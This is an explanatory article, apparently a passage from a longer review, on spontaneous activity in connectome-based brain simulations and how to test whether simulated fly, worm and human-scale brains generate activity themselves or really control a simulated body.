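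The model's silence also prevents it from reproducing some effects of inhibition, because an inhibitory neuron can't lower the activity of a cell that is already inactive. Shiu and colleagues attribute one of the model's mistakes to this. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory cell, Scapula, which connects to a neuron that drives the movement, so Phantom probably works by releasing that neuron from Scapula's inhibition. In the model, Scapula is already inactive, so activating Phantom does nothing.

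Background input can reverse the effect of driving a neuron. DNa01 is a neuron that carries steering commands from the brain to the nerve cord. When Minnick and colleagues drove the left DNa01 in a silent network, the leg motor neurons on the left became more active than those on the right. When every neuron also received random input at 2 pulses a second, driving the same cell lowered activity on the left and raised it on the right, which better matches what happens in the animal. Adding background input can therefore be legitimate, since a model without it may be wrong about any circuit that works by suppression.

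### Models that do fire unprompted

In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (2008), Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman simulated a million neurons of the cortex and the thalamus, the structure that relays most sensory signals to it. The long-range connections followed a scan of a human brain. Random transmitter release started the activity, but after a learning rule had adjusted the synapses, the network could keep firing without that noise. One extra spike in one neuron changed the later firing across the whole model cortex within about half a second. The simulation is good evidence that a simulated network can sustain irregular activity from its own interactions, but much weaker evidence about any real brain's wiring, because the individual connections were statistical guesses and the learning rule set their strengths.

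*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram and colleagues, 2015) describes the Blue Brain Project's model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A piece of cortex that small lacks most of its normal input, so the team applied a constant depolarising current to every cell. The model's synapses also released transmitter spontaneously. Whether the cells fired in synchronised bursts or independently of one another depended on the simulated calcium level, which controls how reliably synapses release transmitter. The pattern of firing therefore came largely from the circuit, although the modellers supplied the current.

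The project's later model, with 4.2 million neurons, has a more elaborate substitute for the missing input. James Isbister and colleagues described it in *Modeling and Simulation of Neocortical Micro- and Mesocircuitry* (2023). Each cell receives a randomly fluctuating conductance, and the team adjusted its size for each layer and class of cell until the firing rates reached chosen fractions of those in living animals. Because the team tuned the rates this way, realistic average rates can't count as a success of the model, though the timing of the firing and how it spreads between layers still can.

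For the fly, the clearest case is *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), who aimed to produce a stable resting state with no stimulus. Without an electron-microscope connectome, they used 20,089 neurons that other researchers had photographed one at a time in different flies, and fitted them into a standard brain. They inferred a connection wherever one cell's output branches came close enough to another's input branches.

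A random current drove every neuron at every time step. It held the voltage at an average of −60 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 3. Since the cells' resting voltage was −70, the "noise" must have included a constant current that raised the voltage by about 10 millivolts. The threshold was −45, five standard deviations above the average, so a cell receiving only this noise fired about 0.004 times a second, or once every four minutes. Across the network that is about 80 spikes a second, and recurrent excitation produced the rest of the activity.

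The simulated neurons became too active. When inhibitory and excitatory synapses had equal weight, the average firing rate rose to nearly 100 spikes a second within one second. The team then varied the relative strength of inhibition from 0.1 to 100. Stronger inhibition delayed the seizure-like activity but never prevented it, and the activity didn't stop once it began. Adding short-term depression finally helped. This is a well-documented effect in which a synapse weakens each time it is used and then recovers. When recovery took 600 milliseconds, the network alternated between quiet periods and bursts of varying length.

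Huang and colleagues ran the same simulation on a rewired control in which each connection went to a random new target. This network stayed unstable even when synapses took a second to recover. Both networks received the same kind of noise, so noise alone can't explain why the original was calmer. Still, the runaway excitation may be partly due to a modelling choice. Huang and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues later treated it as inhibitory, a difference that affects about 6,000 neurons. Experiments in flies mostly support treating it as inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues tried excitatory glutamate in their own model, the false positives in one set of predictions rose from 1% to 16%.

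The extreme case is a simulation whose programmers openly supplied all its activity. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the 2024 fly model on Intel chips designed for spiking networks. When they stimulated only the sugar-sensing neurons, about 0.3% of the network was active. To test how fast the chips could run with more activity, the team made every neuron fire at random, at average rates from 0.5 to 40 spikes a second, and weakened the synapses until their effect was negligible. A video of that run would show activity throughout the fly connectome that looked spontaneous, but shuffling all the connections would make almost no difference to it.

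### When self-sustained firing is an error

Activity that continues with no input may not be genuinely spontaneous, as the odour circuit in the model by Minnick and colleagues illustrates. Their network has 172,433 neurons, taken from a connectome of one fly's brain and nerve cord. They tested it alone before having it steer a simulated body.

Smell receptors in a fly's antennae connect to the antennal lobe. From there, projection neurons carry the signal to about 4,500 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells respond to any one odour, so different odours activate mostly different cells. In the model, 68% responded, and two unrelated odours shared 90% of their most active cells.

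The team then removed the odours. When the network started silent and received no input, no Kenyon cell fired. When the receptors fired 5 times a second, the Kenyon cells began firing, and 67% of them stayed active after that input ended. So without input, the same circuit with the same equations had two stable states, silent and active, and its history determined which one it was in. Someone who saw only the end of the run might report that the fly's learning centre had become spontaneously active.

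The cause was a loop in the antennal lobe. Projection neurons excite local neurons, and 105 of the 429 local neurons excite the projection neurons in return. In the model, every chemical synapse in this loop was excitatory and at full strength. In the fly, much of the excitation from these cells passes through electrical synapses, which the model lacks. Inhibition between the lobe's processing units is also stronger than excitation in the fly. When the team silenced all 105 cells, the share of Kenyon cells that responded to an odour fell from 68% to 2%.

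A misclassified neuron added to the excess activity. The APL neuron, one on each side of the brain, normally inhibits the Kenyon cells and keeps their responses sparse, but the software that predicts transmitters from images had classified it as excitatory. Correcting this error lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 42%, which was still far too high.

When the team reduced the output of the 105 local neurons to 15% of its original strength, the typical response to an odour fell to about 7% of Kenyon cells. They had decided in advance to choose the largest strength that gave a response of 3 to 15% and sufficiently different patterns for two odours, so this agreement with the fly results from tuning. The Kenyon cells now largely followed their input. With no input, 4.2% fired, rising to 43% when all the receptors fired 40 times a second and returning to 4.2% afterwards. Only recordings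 from flies can show whether that remaining 4.2% is lifelike or a smaller version of the same error.

The self-sustained state also interfered with learning. The team had added a rule that weakens the Kenyon cells' output synapses when a punishment signal arrives, so that the fly learns to avoid an odour. In the original network, punishment had almost the same effect without an odour, because the Kenyon cells were already firing. After the correction, the simulated fly learned only when odour and punishment occurred together.

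### How to find the source

The first step is to read the code and list everything that could start a spike: pulses, noise, steady currents, resting voltages above threshold, random starting voltages, and cells programmed to fire at random. Four short simulation runs then distinguish between most of these causes.

1. Turn off every drive on the list, start all the cells at rest and run the model.
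2. Do the same again, but give a brief pulse of input, remove it and wait. The wait has to be many times longer than the slowest process in the model. In the fly model the slowest time constant is 20 milliseconds, so after one second the direct effect of the pulse is gone and any remaining activity must be circulating through the network. If synapses take 600 milliseconds to recover, one second isn't enough.
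3. Turn the drives back on, but set the strength of every synapse to zero.
4. Restore the synapses and run the complete model.

| Main source of the firing | All drives off, from rest | After a brief pulse | Drives on, synapses at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong injected noise or current | silent | falls silent again | fires almost as before |
| Weak noise that the network amplifies | silent | falls silent, or stays on if the network can sustain itself | fires very little |
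| Pacemaker cells | fires | fires | only the pacemakers fire |
| Spontaneous transmitter release | silent, if the release is off too | falls silent again | silent |
| Recurrent excitation | silent | keeps firing | silent |

The difference between the third and fourth runs measures how much activity the network adds. In the speed test by Wang and colleagues, the network added almost none. In the model by Huang and colleagues, noise alone made each cell fire an average of 0.004 spikes a second, and the network turned that into bursts of more than one spike a second. Because the noise stayed on, their published runs don't show whether the bursts would have continued without it.

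If a model combines several sources of activity, it helps to remove them one at a time. Firing in the first run also needs checking, because a hidden current can look like a pacemaker. In a genuine pacemaker model, blocking the relevant ion channel stops the rhythm.

The next check is on the random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so two runs with the same seed should match spike for spike. If they don't, something uncontrolled is varying between them, perhaps how the computer divides up the work, and it needs fixing before any other comparison means much.

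Changing the random seed shows whether the level of activity depends on the particular noise. In the odour circuit, different seeds changed the share of active Kenyon cells by only about 0.03 percentage points, so the network determined that share, not the particular noise. The cause of exact timing is harder to identify. If a burst comes at a different moment with each seed, the noise may have caused it, but in a chaotic network any tiny difference would also have moved it. Two further tests help. The first keeps the noise sequence and changes the starting voltages. If the spikes soon fall into the same pattern anyway, the noise is determining that pattern. The second saves the complete state of the model just before an event and continues from there with many different seeds. If nearly every continuation produces the same event, the network's state had already determined it.

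The last test is to lower the background input in steps and record how the activity changes. If the activity shrinks smoothly to nothing, the background was driving it. If it holds steady and then collapses below some level, the network generates much of the activity itself but needs a minimum of background input, as a piece of real cortex may when it is cut off from the rest of the brain. If it continues with no background input, it is self-sustained. Once the network has fallen silent, the background should be raised again in steps. If the activity returns at a higher level of background than the one at which it disappeared, the network has two stable states, and the next step is to find the loop responsible and compare its synapses with the animal's.

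The level of background also affects which pathways work. Minnick and colleagues tested 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 random pulses a second in every neuron. At 2, the response of the proboscis motor neuron to sugar no longer passed their criterion. The pathway that triggers the fly's escape jump still worked at 10 but not at 20. At 20, the only tested pathway that still worked was a command for grooming with the front legs. A modeller who turns up the background until the simulated animal starts to move may therefore have changed what the brain can respond to. Modellers should instead choose the level from recordings of a living fly before attaching the body.

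## Comparing self-generated activity with that of a living brain

Researchers can use recordings from a living animal to test a simulation, as well as to set its level of background input. The recordings show what a brain does when nothing around it changes, so researchers can check whether the simulation's unprompted activity has the same patterns. A match is much less informative if the modellers adjusted the model until it matched, or if almost any noisy system would produce the same pattern.

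### What counts as self-organised

Self-organisation is order that arises from local interactions without anyone building it in or fitting it. Applause in a concert hall sometimes synchronises because each person adjusts to the people nearby. If someone on stage beats time, the clapping may be just as regular, but it isn't self-organised.

In a brain simulation, the modeller always puts in the local interactions, meaning the cells, the synapses and the wiring. The large-scale pattern must not also be hidden in the injected input or in the data that set the parameters. A test could go like this:

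1. Define the pattern as something measurable before running the model, such as "bursts that involve a third of the cells, one to three times a second".
2. Set all synapses to zero and leave the background input on. If the pattern survives, it came from the input.
3. List every parameter and the data that fixed it. If those data included the pattern, or something closely related, the modellers fitted it.
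4. Start from many different states and random seeds. A self-organised pattern should come back, though not at the same moments.
5. Disturb it, for example by silencing a tenth of the cells for 100 milliseconds, and see whether it re-forms.
6. Change the interactions by blocking inhibition or shuffling the connections. If the pattern survives the shuffle, it may still be self-organised, but it doesn't depend on this particular brain's wiring.

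The fly model by Huang and colleagues does fairly well, since its bursts came from the network rather than the noise, and the rewired version behaved differently. The third step is less clear, because the team adjusted the model partly to make it stable, but the alternation of quiet periods and bursts seems to have been a by-product.

Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, describe another good candidate, a model of the macaque cortex that connects 30 areas using measured pathways. Without training on a memory task, the model holds information in working memory through self-sustained activity spread over several areas.

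### What living brains do at rest

The worm gives modellers the most complete target for comparison with a simulation. Saul Kato and colleagues (2015), in *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, filmed calcium signals from about a hundred head neurons in worms held still. Most of the active neurons took part in one shared pattern, and three combined signals captured about two thirds of the variation. Plotted against one another, these signals repeatedly traced a branching loop. The team compared identified neurons with those of freely crawling worms and matched stretches of the loop to forward crawling, reversing and turning, so the immobilised worms were running through the commands for movement. The cycle continued even when the team silenced AVA, a pair of neurons that normally carries the reversal command.

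A worm simulation without a stimulus should therefore go round a similar loop and spend a similar time on each part of it. The simulated premotor circuit described earlier fails this comparison because it settles at a fixed point.

Spontaneous activity in the mouse visual cortex is harder to summarise because it varies in many independent ways at once and depends on the animal's state. In *Structure of spontaneous activity in mouse visual cortex*, Haydaroglu, Schmutz and colleagues (2025) call its organising principles unclear. *Invariant activity sequences across the mouse brain* reports one regularity. Hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex, tracked for several weeks, responded to stimuli in a sequence with fixed delays, and the sequences persisted during spontaneous activity. These sequences are a useful target for simulations because a model could easily have the right firing rates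 and still get the order wrong.

In people, most of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Bharat Biswal and colleagues reported in 1995 that signals from the left and right motor areas rise and fall together over tens of seconds in people who are lying still. Researchers have since found several resting-state networks, which are sets of regions whose slow fluctuations correlate when a person is not doing a task.

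During deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between firing and near-silence about once a second or more slowly. The cortex generates these slow waves partly on its own, since a slab of cat cortex cut off from the rest of the brain still produces them. One common explanation is adaptation, in which neurons become less excitable the longer they fire, until the active period ends.

Neuronal avalanches are cascades of activity with a silent gap before and after. In *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (2003), John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded them with grids of 60 electrodes in slices and cultures of rat cortex. Avalanche sizes followed a power law, with small avalanches common and large ones rare. Many researchers took this as a sign that the cortex sits at a critical point between a state where activity dies out and one where it grows uncontrollably. Researchers still dispute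 whether this is true of intact, waking animals.

### Firing rates and functional connectivity

The simplest comparison is between firing-rate distributions. Researchers count each neuron's spikes over a fixed period, divide by the time and draw a histogram of the rates, once for the animal and once for the model. They need the whole distribution because very different networks can have the same mean rate. The mean is 5 spikes a second if every cell fires at that rate, but also if 90% of cells fire once a second and the rest 41 times. Cortex is much more like the second case, with many slow cells and a few fast ones. A common measure of the mismatch is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

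To compare functional connectivity, researchers first average the activity in each region to get one time course per region. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of time courses, which for 86 regions gives 86 × 85 / 2 = 3,655 numbers. They do this for both the animal and the model, then correlate the two lists. Two recordings of the same animal don't match perfectly either, so the correlation between their lists serves as an upper benchmark. If that correlation is 0.8, then 0.75 is a very good result for the model.

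A model of neurons can be compared with a brain scan only after adding a model of how blood vessels respond to neural activity. Bossard and colleagues make the general point that scanners and electrodes pool and filter neural activity, so even a population model needs a step that converts its output into the measured signal. This step also gives the modeller more settings to adjust.

Good functional connectivity is a modest achievement, because noise spreading through roughly correct wiring can produce it. Take two regions with activities x₁ and x₂:

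dx₁/dt = −x₁ + w x₂ + noise

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + w x₁ + noise

If the two noise terms are independent and equally strong, the long-run correlation between the regions is exactly w, so w = 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.6. But without the noise, both activities decay to zero and stay there. A match with the correlation in a living brain would therefore be evidence for the wiring, but it would not show whether the model can keep itself active.

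This measure is easy to confuse with the correlation between a simulated time course and a recorded one. The fluctuations in two resting scans of the same person, taken on different days, won't line up second by second. Even a perfect model would therefore correlate at about zero with any particular resting scan, unless the model used data from that scan.

### Avalanches and the branching ratio

To find avalanches, researchers divide the recording into short bins, often a few milliseconds long. A run of active bins between two empty ones is an avalanche. Its size s is the number of spikes and its duration T is the number of bins. Near a critical point, theory predicts

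P(s) ∝ s^(−a) and P(T) ∝ T^(−b)

with a = 1.5 and b = 2 in the simplest case. An avalanche 100 times larger is then 1,000 times rarer. The exponents also have to fit together, because the average size of avalanches of duration T should grow as T^((b−1)/(a−1)), which here is T².

The branching ratio is the m of the previous section, the average number of further spikes per spike, counted here in the next bin. Suppose nine successive bins contain

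2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0

spikes. There are two avalanches, of sizes 8 and 2. The six active bins contain 10 spikes in total, and the bins that come directly after them contain 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 7. The estimate of m is 7/10 = 0.7. On average, one spike then sets off a chain of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) spikes, including itself, or about 3.3. At m = 0.98 the chain averages 50 spikes, and at m = 1 the average has no limit.

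This simple method goes wrong when the electrodes miss most of the cells, as they always do in a mammal, because many of the spikes that follow are in unrecorded neurons. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, found a way round the problem. They calculate how strongly activity predicts activity one bin later, two bins later and so on. If r_k is the slope of that prediction after k bins, then

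r_k = c mᵏ

where c depends on how much of the network the electrodes miss. Suppose r₁ is 0.49 and r₂ is 0.48. The first value alone suggests m = 0.49, but the ratio of the two cancels c and gives 0.98. Wilting and Priesemann did get values of about 0.98 from rats, cats and monkeys, which would put living cortex close to the critical point but slightly below it.

The method assumes that the external input is steady. A slow fluctuation in input shared by all the cells makes activity predict later activity, which raises the estimate of m even if no cell affects any other. In a simulation, researchers can check the effect of a spike more directly. They can save the model's state, run it twice from that state with the same noise sequence, add one spike to the second run and count the difference in spikes in the next bin. The average difference over many repetitions is the effect of one spike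 with the input held equal.

### The largest simulations so far

Three recent simulations are large enough to invite comparison with a mammal's brain. None of them is a copy of an individual's synapses.

| | Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | Fudan University's digital brain (2023) | CerebroSim (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 9 million | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion |
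| Neuron model | hundreds of compartments per cell | leaky integrate-and-fire | leaky integrate-and-fire |
| Background drive | not given in the announcements | fluctuating random current into every neuron | independent Poisson input |
| Plasticity | none | none in the model's equations | none |
| Comparison with biology | none in the announcements | correlation with brain scans, after fitting | spike plots judged by eye |

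The mouse simulation has by far the most detailed cells. The Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the project, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that the simulation covers 86 regions. The University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025), a Japanese version of the announcement, describes six-layered columns of cells with 15 types of ion channel. Even this model simplifies the cells' branches, because its simulator, Neulite, specialises in a kind of cell model with active channels at the cell body and passive branches, whereas real neurons have active channels in their branches too.

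Simulating one second of mouse brain activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and a detailed version of the senses. He also cautioned that getting such a model to run doesn't make it complete or accurate. An accompanying video shows flashing cells in a "resting state", which presumably means that the modellers gave no stimulus. A viewer can't tell from the video whether the pattern of flashes is lifelike.

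In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the Fudan team of Lu, Zeng and colleagues started from a person's brain scans and divided the brain into three-millimetre cubes called voxels. The scans determined how many neurons each voxel got and how likely it was to connect to each of the others. Within those limits, the connections were random. Each neuron in the cortex had 1,000 inputs, and each neuron in the cerebellum had 100. Every neuron also got its own randomly fluctuating current "to maintain network activity".

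The team then used data assimilation, a technique also used in weather forecasting. In its usual form, a computer runs the model forward briefly, compares the result with the next measurement, adjusts the model's settings to reduce the error, and repeats. After this, the model's signals correlated with the person's at above 0.65 in a visual task. The stimuli probably account for part of that correlation, because any model whose input rises whenever the person sees something will follow the scan to some extent. A fair baseline would therefore use only the timing of the stimuli, without a simulated brain.

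In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design at Sun Yat-sen University, with about twice as many synapses. Their model ran on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer. To save memory, the software can run without storing a list of synapses. When a neuron fires, a random number generator regenerates its targets from a fixed seed, so the neuron always gets the same connections.

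Feng and colleagues aimed to reproduce the resting activity of a healthy brain and an epileptic one. Their evidence is two plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch, about one neuron in 15 million. They describe the healthy plot as steadier and the epileptic one as more clustered, but they don't quantify either difference or include a recording from a person for comparison. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking models and MRI signals, and hope that better models of blood flow will close it. That may help, but the mismatch could also mean that the simulated firing is wrong.

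### Why the number of neurons proves little

With enough computing power, a researcher could simulate 86 billion unconnected neurons and feed each one random pulses until it fired five times a second. The model would have as many neurons as a human brain and a plausible average firing rate, but its neurons would not interact. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* cycles through its motor commands with about 300 neurons.

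The human total is also misleading because roughly 80% of the neurons are in the cerebellum. CerebroSim places 70 billion of its neurons outside the cortex, in 1,536 of its nearly 20,000 voxels. Nearly all the neurons in a real cerebellum are granule cells, which have a few inputs each and don't excite one another. The Fudan model instead uses 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory cells there, as it does in the brainstem. Most of its 86 billion neurons therefore belong to a generic network that doesn't resemble the tissue it represents.

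Measures of a simulation's computing performance can be irrelevant to whether it behaves like a brain. Lu and colleagues timed their model at average firing rates of about 7, 15 and 30 spikes a second, and labelled these the alpha, beta and gamma rhythms. But a rhythm requires the activity of many cells to rise and fall together, so neurons that each fire at random 7 times a second don't produce a 7-per-second wave. The paper was an entry for a computing prize, and it lists its achievements as scalability and speed. Simulating nearly as many neurons as a human brain has isn't new either. According to the paper, IBM's Compass simulator had already run 65 billion.

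A later study by the same group offers some evidence on the other side. In *Imitating and exploring human brain's resting and task-performing states*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fitted models of up to 20 billion neurons to individual scans and found that the match improved as the model came closer to the brain in scale and architecture. The improvement with architecture is encouraging, but the improvement with scale may partly be an effect of averaging. If 100 neurons fire independently 5 times a second, their total over one second varies by about 4.5%; for a million neurons, it varies by about 0.045%. A larger model therefore gives a smoother signal in each region, which is easier to fit to a scan even if the model's dynamics are no more lifelike.

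Ruohan Zhang argues in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* that we should ask how much of an individual's living brain we can observe and use to constrain the model. By that standard, both human-scale models are very loosely constrained. A voxel of the Fudan cortex contains about 834,000 neurons, and the scan supplies a few averages for all of them.

### Fitting is not prediction

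Data assimilation is a legitimate way to estimate unknown parameters, but it is a mistake to use the same data again to show that the model is right. The Fudan team's later correlation of 0.75, mentioned at the start, has this weakness, because a model with the wrong mechanism could be flexible enough to follow the scan just as well.

The remedy is to fit the model to some of the recordings, freeze every setting and then compare the model's activity with the recordings held back. Neighbouring moments in a scan are so similar that holding back every tenth one hardly tests the model. A scan from another day is a better test, and a scan from a different condition is better still, for example one recorded during sleep when the model was fitted to a waking brain.

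The Blue Brain Project's rat cortex model comes closer to this. The team set the strength of each type of synapse from measurements of single connections and didn't readjust it to get lifelike activity in the network. To fit the activity of the whole network, they tuned only the background input described earlier, which took ten parameters. With the model in one of the resulting states, the team reproduced and extended five published studies of rodent sensory cortex, according to *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*. These tests covered behaviour the team hadn't fitted the model to reproduce, but they weren't blind, because the team chose the studies and knew their results.

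### Power laws from noise

A power law in the avalanche sizes looks like strong evidence because it seems too specific to arise by chance. In fact it can arise when no neuron influences any other. Suppose that, once an avalanche has started, each following bin is empty with probability q. The chance that the avalanche lasts exactly T bins is (1 − q)^(T−1) q, which falls off exponentially and is nothing like a power law. Now let q vary from one avalanche to the next, because some outside influence makes all the cells more or less excitable, and let every value between 0 and 1 be equally likely. Averaging over q gives

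P(T) = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)^(T−1) q dq = 1 / (T(T + 1))

For long avalanches this is almost exactly T^(−2), the exponent that theory predicts for a critical brain.

Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe made this problem widely known. In *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?* (2010), they analysed electrical recordings from the brain and found avalanche sizes that looked like a power law on logarithmic axes. The fit changed with the threshold for counting an event and failed a stricter statistical test, and artificial noise signals produced similar apparent power laws. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2017), they found power laws in simulated networks that were active but not critical, even after replacing the neurons with independent random units.

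Brains may still operate at a critical point, but anyone who reports avalanches in a simulation should also analyse the same model with its synapses set to zero, and a set of independent units with the same changes in overall rate. The power law is evidence of criticality only if these controls don't produce it. A straight line on logarithmic axes isn't an adequate fit, so the analysis should also compare the power law with alternatives such as a lognormal distribution, and repeat the comparison with different bin widths.

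### Shuffled wiring and predicted disturbances

A rewired control tests whether the brain's own wiring matters, but the result can depend on the model's settings. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* used connection data from the Allen Institute, and a reviewer worried that the advantage of realistic wiring might be confined to a narrow range of settings. The modellers satisfied the reviewer by repeating the comparison across frequency bands. The difference was small in the slowest band, delta, which a single comparison at a favourable setting would not have shown.

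What to shuffle depends on the model. In CerebroSim, the individual connections are already random, so shuffling them inside a voxel would change almost nothing. The informative control would shuffle the table of pathways between voxels, which came from the scans, and keep the number of connections the same. If the shuffled model resembled a resting brain as closely as the original did, the resemblance wouldn't come from human anatomy.

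The effect of a disturbance is harder to predict correctly just by fitting a model to data, especially when the modellers publish the prediction before anyone does the experiment. For slow waves, the disturbance could be a change in adaptation. Bossard and colleagues describe a whole-brain model in which changes to receptors and adaptation shift the activity between patterns like those of waking, anaesthesia and deep sleep. The published descriptions of the Fudan model and CerebroSim include neither adaptation nor synapses that weaken with use, so it isn't clear how either model could switch to sleep-like activity.

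The worm is the best animal for trying all of these tests together. Modellers could fit a simulation to recordings from half of the animals, then check the length and order of its unprompted cycles against the other half. They would then silence the AVA neurons in the simulation. The cycle continues in a living worm when AVA is silenced, so a simulation whose cycle stops has the wrong source for its rhythm, even if it closely matched the undisturbed recordings.

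## Checking whether the simulated brain controls its body

A simulated brain can show lifelike activity and still have little influence on its body. A brain-body interface converts the activity of the neurons into commands, and usually a separate program, the body controller, turns those commands into joint movements. If the controller can already produce walking by itself, the body may walk with almost any brain attached.

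To estimate how much each part of the simulation contributes to the behaviour, researchers can replace one part at a time with something simpler and see how much the behaviour changes. The result depends heavily on the replacement. For example, a simulation may perform far better with its connectome than with a shuffled copy, but no better than with a single fixed number in the connectome's place.

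### From virtual sugar to a step in Eon's fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published physical model of a fly with 87 independent joints. Eon's own contribution was to connect them in a loop:

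1. A leg or the proboscis touches virtual sugar, and the software makes the matching taste neurons in the brain model fire.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The interface reads a handful of output neurons. oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 set the steering, a few antennal neurons start grooming, and the proboscis motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.
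4. Body controllers convert these signals into joint movements. The walking controllers are slightly modified NeuroMechFly ones, which learned to walk by imitating real flies.
5. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop begins again.

Very little information passes from brain to body in step 3. A neuron that fires 100 times a second produces an average of 1.5 spikes in 15 milliseconds. Unless the interface averages over several exchanges, it usually counts one or two spikes from each of a few cells, and the controller has to compute the rest of the leg movements. Eon Systems accepts that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

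A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's model has no cord, so the body controllers replace it. The company compares the model's few output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which one can predict much of what the car will do without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but it also means the walking comes from outside the brain model.

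The team set the links between firing and movement by hand, such as how strongly a steering neuron turns the body, and Eon Systems calls these choices somewhat arbitrary. The company describes the visual system's activity as "decorative" because that activity hardly affects what the fly does. The virtual body can't yet flee from an approaching object, and the brain model largely lacks hunger, learning and hormones. The company cautions against taking the results as proof that wiring alone can reproduce the fly's whole range of behaviour.

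It isn't clear what makes the fly walk before it has tasted anything. Without input, no neurons fire in the 2024 brain model, so if Eon used it unchanged, the walking must start in the controller or in neurons that the software stimulates. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist's account of a partial replication, points to stimulation. The hobbyist first thought that the taste of sugar made the fly walk forwards, but then concluded from a pre-release version of the code that the software was forcing a neuron called P9 to fire. That would mean the programmers prompted the walk. The evidence is weak, because it is one amateur's reading of the code and Eon names oDN1, not P9, as the neuron for forward speed.

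### The critics' case

The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself works on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that already balances, walks and grooms can turn noisy or badly timed signals into neat steps. With such a body, even a random generator or a model of another animal's brain might seem to behave like a fly. The task may also be too easy. If the only sensible actions are to groom when dusty, follow the cue and eat at the food, a short script could produce the same video. The foundation wants researchers to compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, both during a task and when the fly isn't doing one.

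Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly in this way. Because Eon hasn't published the details, he can't tell whether its model is more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agrees. He told the magazine that the fly is not "a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

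The critics are right about the walking. The case that the simulated brain controls the body is stronger for grooming and feeding, because there is good evidence, described below, that the brain model connects the right senses to the right output neurons. Steering is harder to credit to the model. If the programmers decide that activity in the left DNa02 neuron means "turn left", a left turn reflects their decision and is not evidence about the wiring between that neuron and the legs.

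### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a similar point with a deliberately absurd model. They connected the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body and got the body to walk.

The fly body produces 148 sensor readings of the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles change. The team mixed these readings at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that detects smells in a worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee. The worm's connections stayed fixed. A separate artificial network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The team trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error to earn a reward, in this case for matching the joint movements of real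 flies.

The resulting walk had realistic joint angles and leg coordination. The simulated worm neurons also became rhythmically active, because the stepping legs sent rhythmic signals back to them. A viewer who saw the neurons and legs side by side might easily conclude that the brain was producing the rhythm.

A lifelike walk is not evidence for a brain model if a trained network connects the brain to the legs, because the walk can come from the training data. Eon's fly doesn't quite fit this description. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, whereas Eon Systems describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In either design, the skill of walking comes from outside the connectome.

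Brunton and colleagues also claim that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm connectome equally well, but they didn't test this. One of the journal's reviewers asked them to try a random network, a shuffled worm connectome and simpler systems. Another pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied useful oscillations. A third doubted, for much the same reason, that the model was "scientifically meaningless", and suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with a behaviour such as visual navigation. The editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more analysis. A simpler control would remove the worm network and send the mixed sensor readings straight to the decoder. The worm network would be unnecessary if the fly still learned to walk.

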